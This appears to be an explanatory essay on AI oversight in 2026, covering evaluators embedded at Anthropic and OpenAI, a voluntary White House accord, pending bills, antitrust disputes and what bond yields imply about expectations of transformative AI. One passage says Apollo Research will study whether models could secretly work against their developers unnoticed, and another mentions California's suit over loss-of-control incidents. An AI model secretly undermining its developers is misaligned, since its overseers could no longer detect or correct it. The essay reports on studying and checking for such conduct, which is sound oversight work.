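Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and verify that the companies keep their promises. Anthropic has gone furthest with this arrangement. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

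METR's report on the pace of research, which began before this arrangement, shows how much redactions can matter. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that removing so much evidence makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other companies how to go faster. Openness and safety do conflict here, but a small group of reviewers from other institutions, bound to secrecy, could check the evidence without publishing it.

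Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. The programme it announced in November is narrower. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

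Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz describes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who contact it and aren't on an approved list. An employee who has noticed something alarming is unlikely to report it under those conditions. OpenAI says it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

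In both cases, the companies choose who examines them. That would matter less if a law gave evaluators access, since they could then publish an unfavorable report without worrying that the company would shut them out.

### The accord and the bills

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to make sure the models don't break into other systems. Each will have an internal team that tests these controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from both.

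Unlike most safety plans, the accord has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are due to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees aim to review compliance by the same date. These dates fall well within even a two-year timeline.

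The accord is much weaker on substance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. It requires companies to fix problems they find, but none of its four layers sets a level of risk at which they must stop training, so a company could meet every deadline without slowing down.

Binding rules would take longer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before Congress as of 4 December, none of which has passed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest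 to the five requirements because it would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Eighteen months is 75% of a two-year timeline and 30% of a five-year one. Even if the president signed the draft today, someone who expects transformative AI in two years would expect only six months of protection before it arrived. If Congress took six months to pass the draft, they would expect none. On Nadia's longer timeline, there is about a 19% chance that transformative AI arrives within the 18 months. If AI progress everywhere were now twice as fast as before, as METR estimates it is at Anthropic, those 18 months would bring about three years of progress at the old pace.

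Regulators need time to hire experts and write rules, so some delay is reasonable. METR already has people inside Anthropic, and Congress could shorten the delay by requiring similar access at every leading company within weeks, while the Commerce Department prepares the harder rules. State governments can also act sooner. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face.

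### Why companies say they can't slow down alone

Anthropic's main defence is that one careful company can't make the world safe by stopping. It argues in its policy that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would support a pause if several leading companies in several countries stopped on the same terms. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", reasoning that at least one of those companies would refuse.

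The defence is a reasonable explanation of why a company keeps going, but it changes what the company can claim about the risk. Suppose the risk is 2% if the leading companies slow down together and 20% if they race. With a 15% chance of an agreement to slow down, the overall risk is 0.15 × 2% + 0.85 × 20%, or about 17%. Someone who puts the overall risk below 5% would have to think the chance of an agreement is above 83%.

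Someone who relies on this defence should say that AI risk is manageable with coordination, and how likely that coordination is. Amodei came close to saying the first part in September, when he wrote that two of his three steps needed action by the whole industry or by governments.

So far governments have given little reason to expect coordination. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. But the two countries have begun on a smaller step. Amodei mentions White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

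The defence also covers only one of the five requirements fully. A company that stops training may lose its lead, but it loses much less by publishing the risk it would accept, specifying fixed warning signs, or letting outsiders talk freely to its staff. Acting alone can even lead rivals to follow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman responded to Amodei's promise of outside evaluators by saying OpenAI would have them too. OpenAI's version turned out weaker, but it might not have existed without Anthropic's promise.

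### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices or deprive customers of better products. A promise between AI companies to train models more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

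He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said that safety work didn't have to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They argued that public statements by the companies' leaders in favour of slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

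The lawsuit makes the companies' caution easier to understand, since even speaking in favour of a slowdown has led to legal costs for them. But the law doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own, or the government from ordering all of them to. Pachocki's proposal may partly avoid the problem, because each company would adopt the limits individually. If they all did so within a week of one another, a court might still ask whether they had privately agreed to it.

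If an antitrust waiver lets companies discuss how fast to improve their models, they could also use the meetings to keep out new competitors or keep prices high. Guidance that lets them share test results and safety methods, but requires a government official to be present when they discuss speed, would remove much of this risk. A law that sets the speed limit would remove more of it, because the companies would not need to agree on one themselves.

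### Who benefits from believing both

The beliefs that AI will soon transform the world and that its risks are manageable suit an AI company well. If AI were far off, investors would pay less for the company. If the risks were unmanageable, the government should probably close the company. Someone who holds both beliefs can see the company's work as urgent and permissible.

Critics suspect the warnings are also part of the sales pitch. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that the big companies are joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI. Alberto notes that some readers saw Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's listing. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7% on the morning the six-week delay made headlines,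 though index funds also had to buy them that day.

Peer opinion can have a similar effect without any money. People at AI companies work with others who expect rapid progress and have decided that taking part is right. Those who conclude otherwise tend to leave, so the remaining staff look more united than the evidence alone would make them.

But people can also have incentives to worry. A safety nonprofit raises money more easily if donors are frightened, a campaigner who decides the danger is small loses a cause, and people in some circles treat a high estimate of the risk as a sign of seriousness. An established company may also exaggerate the danger to get rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

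These suspicions are a reason to give less weight to what people with a stake in the answer say. Suppose a chief executive would call the risk manageable 95% of the time if it were and 80% of the time if it weren't. A listener who thought there was a 50% chance that the risk was manageable should raise that only to about 54% after hearing the claim. The same arithmetic applies to a campaigner who would call the risk unmanageable whether or not it was. Either speaker could still have a good argument, even with a bad motive.

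Evidence from people who expected something different is more useful. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected AI to be speeding up Anthropic's research substantially, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They had no shares to sell, and they ended up estimating a speed-up of about two times, so short timelines are hard to dismiss as salesmanship. The belief that the risks are manageable has no comparable support, since METR agreed that the risk was low mostly because the models it reviewed were weak.

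### What bond markets imply

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices offer a check on beliefs that are easy to state. Share prices are hard to interpret because an AI company's shares could rise on ordinary profits. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, proposes using real interest rates (interest rates adjusted for inflation) instead. It develops an argument they first published in 2023.

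People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in ten years, because extra money will mean less to them then, and no reason to save for that time if they expect to be dead. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders. The prospect of transformative AI should therefore raise long-term real interest rates whether the outcome is wonderful or catastrophic. The three economists also found that long-term real rates have tended to be higher where people expected faster growth.

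To see the size of the effect in a simplified case, suppose people care equally about the present and the future, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If incomes are certain to grow by 2% a year, the ten-year real interest rate is 2%. The table shows how that rate changes if people expect something else to happen in five years.

| What people expect | Ten-year real rate |
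|---|---|
| 2% growth throughout | 2% |
| 20% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year | 3.6% |
| 20% chance that everyone dies | 4.2% |
| Certainty that growth jumps to 30% a year | 16% |

The values in the second and third rows are close, so interest rates contain information about whether investors expect transformative AI but very little about whether they think it is manageable. The last row is the forecast of someone who is sure of both beliefs and expects an economic boom.

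Actual interest rates are far below that. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.4% in early 2023 and about 2% during 2025. Chow and colleagues concluded in 2023 that markets weren't expecting transformative AI, good or bad, within thirty years. The rise since then might reflect AI, but government borrowing and central bank policy could easily explain it.

In contrast, the follow-up study *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that long-term American bond yields typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard economic model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth, or thought an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance less likely. The study covers only a small number of releases, all before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026.

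Interest rates are also a poor measure of beliefs held with moderate confidence. A 20% chance of a boom adds only 1.6 percentage points to rates in the example, and ordinary changes in economic policy can move them by as much. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down. So the bond market is good evidence that investors as a group don't think AI is almost certain to transform the economy within five years, but it doesn't rule out that they see a one-in-five chance.

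Anyone who is nearly certain that AI will soon cause an economic boom could bet on it by borrowing at a low fixed rate for ten years or more and repaying the loan from a much larger income after the boom. Few people seem to have done this on a scale that would move the market. Some can't borrow that much, and others may fear that the boom will come later than they expect, after the repayments fall due.
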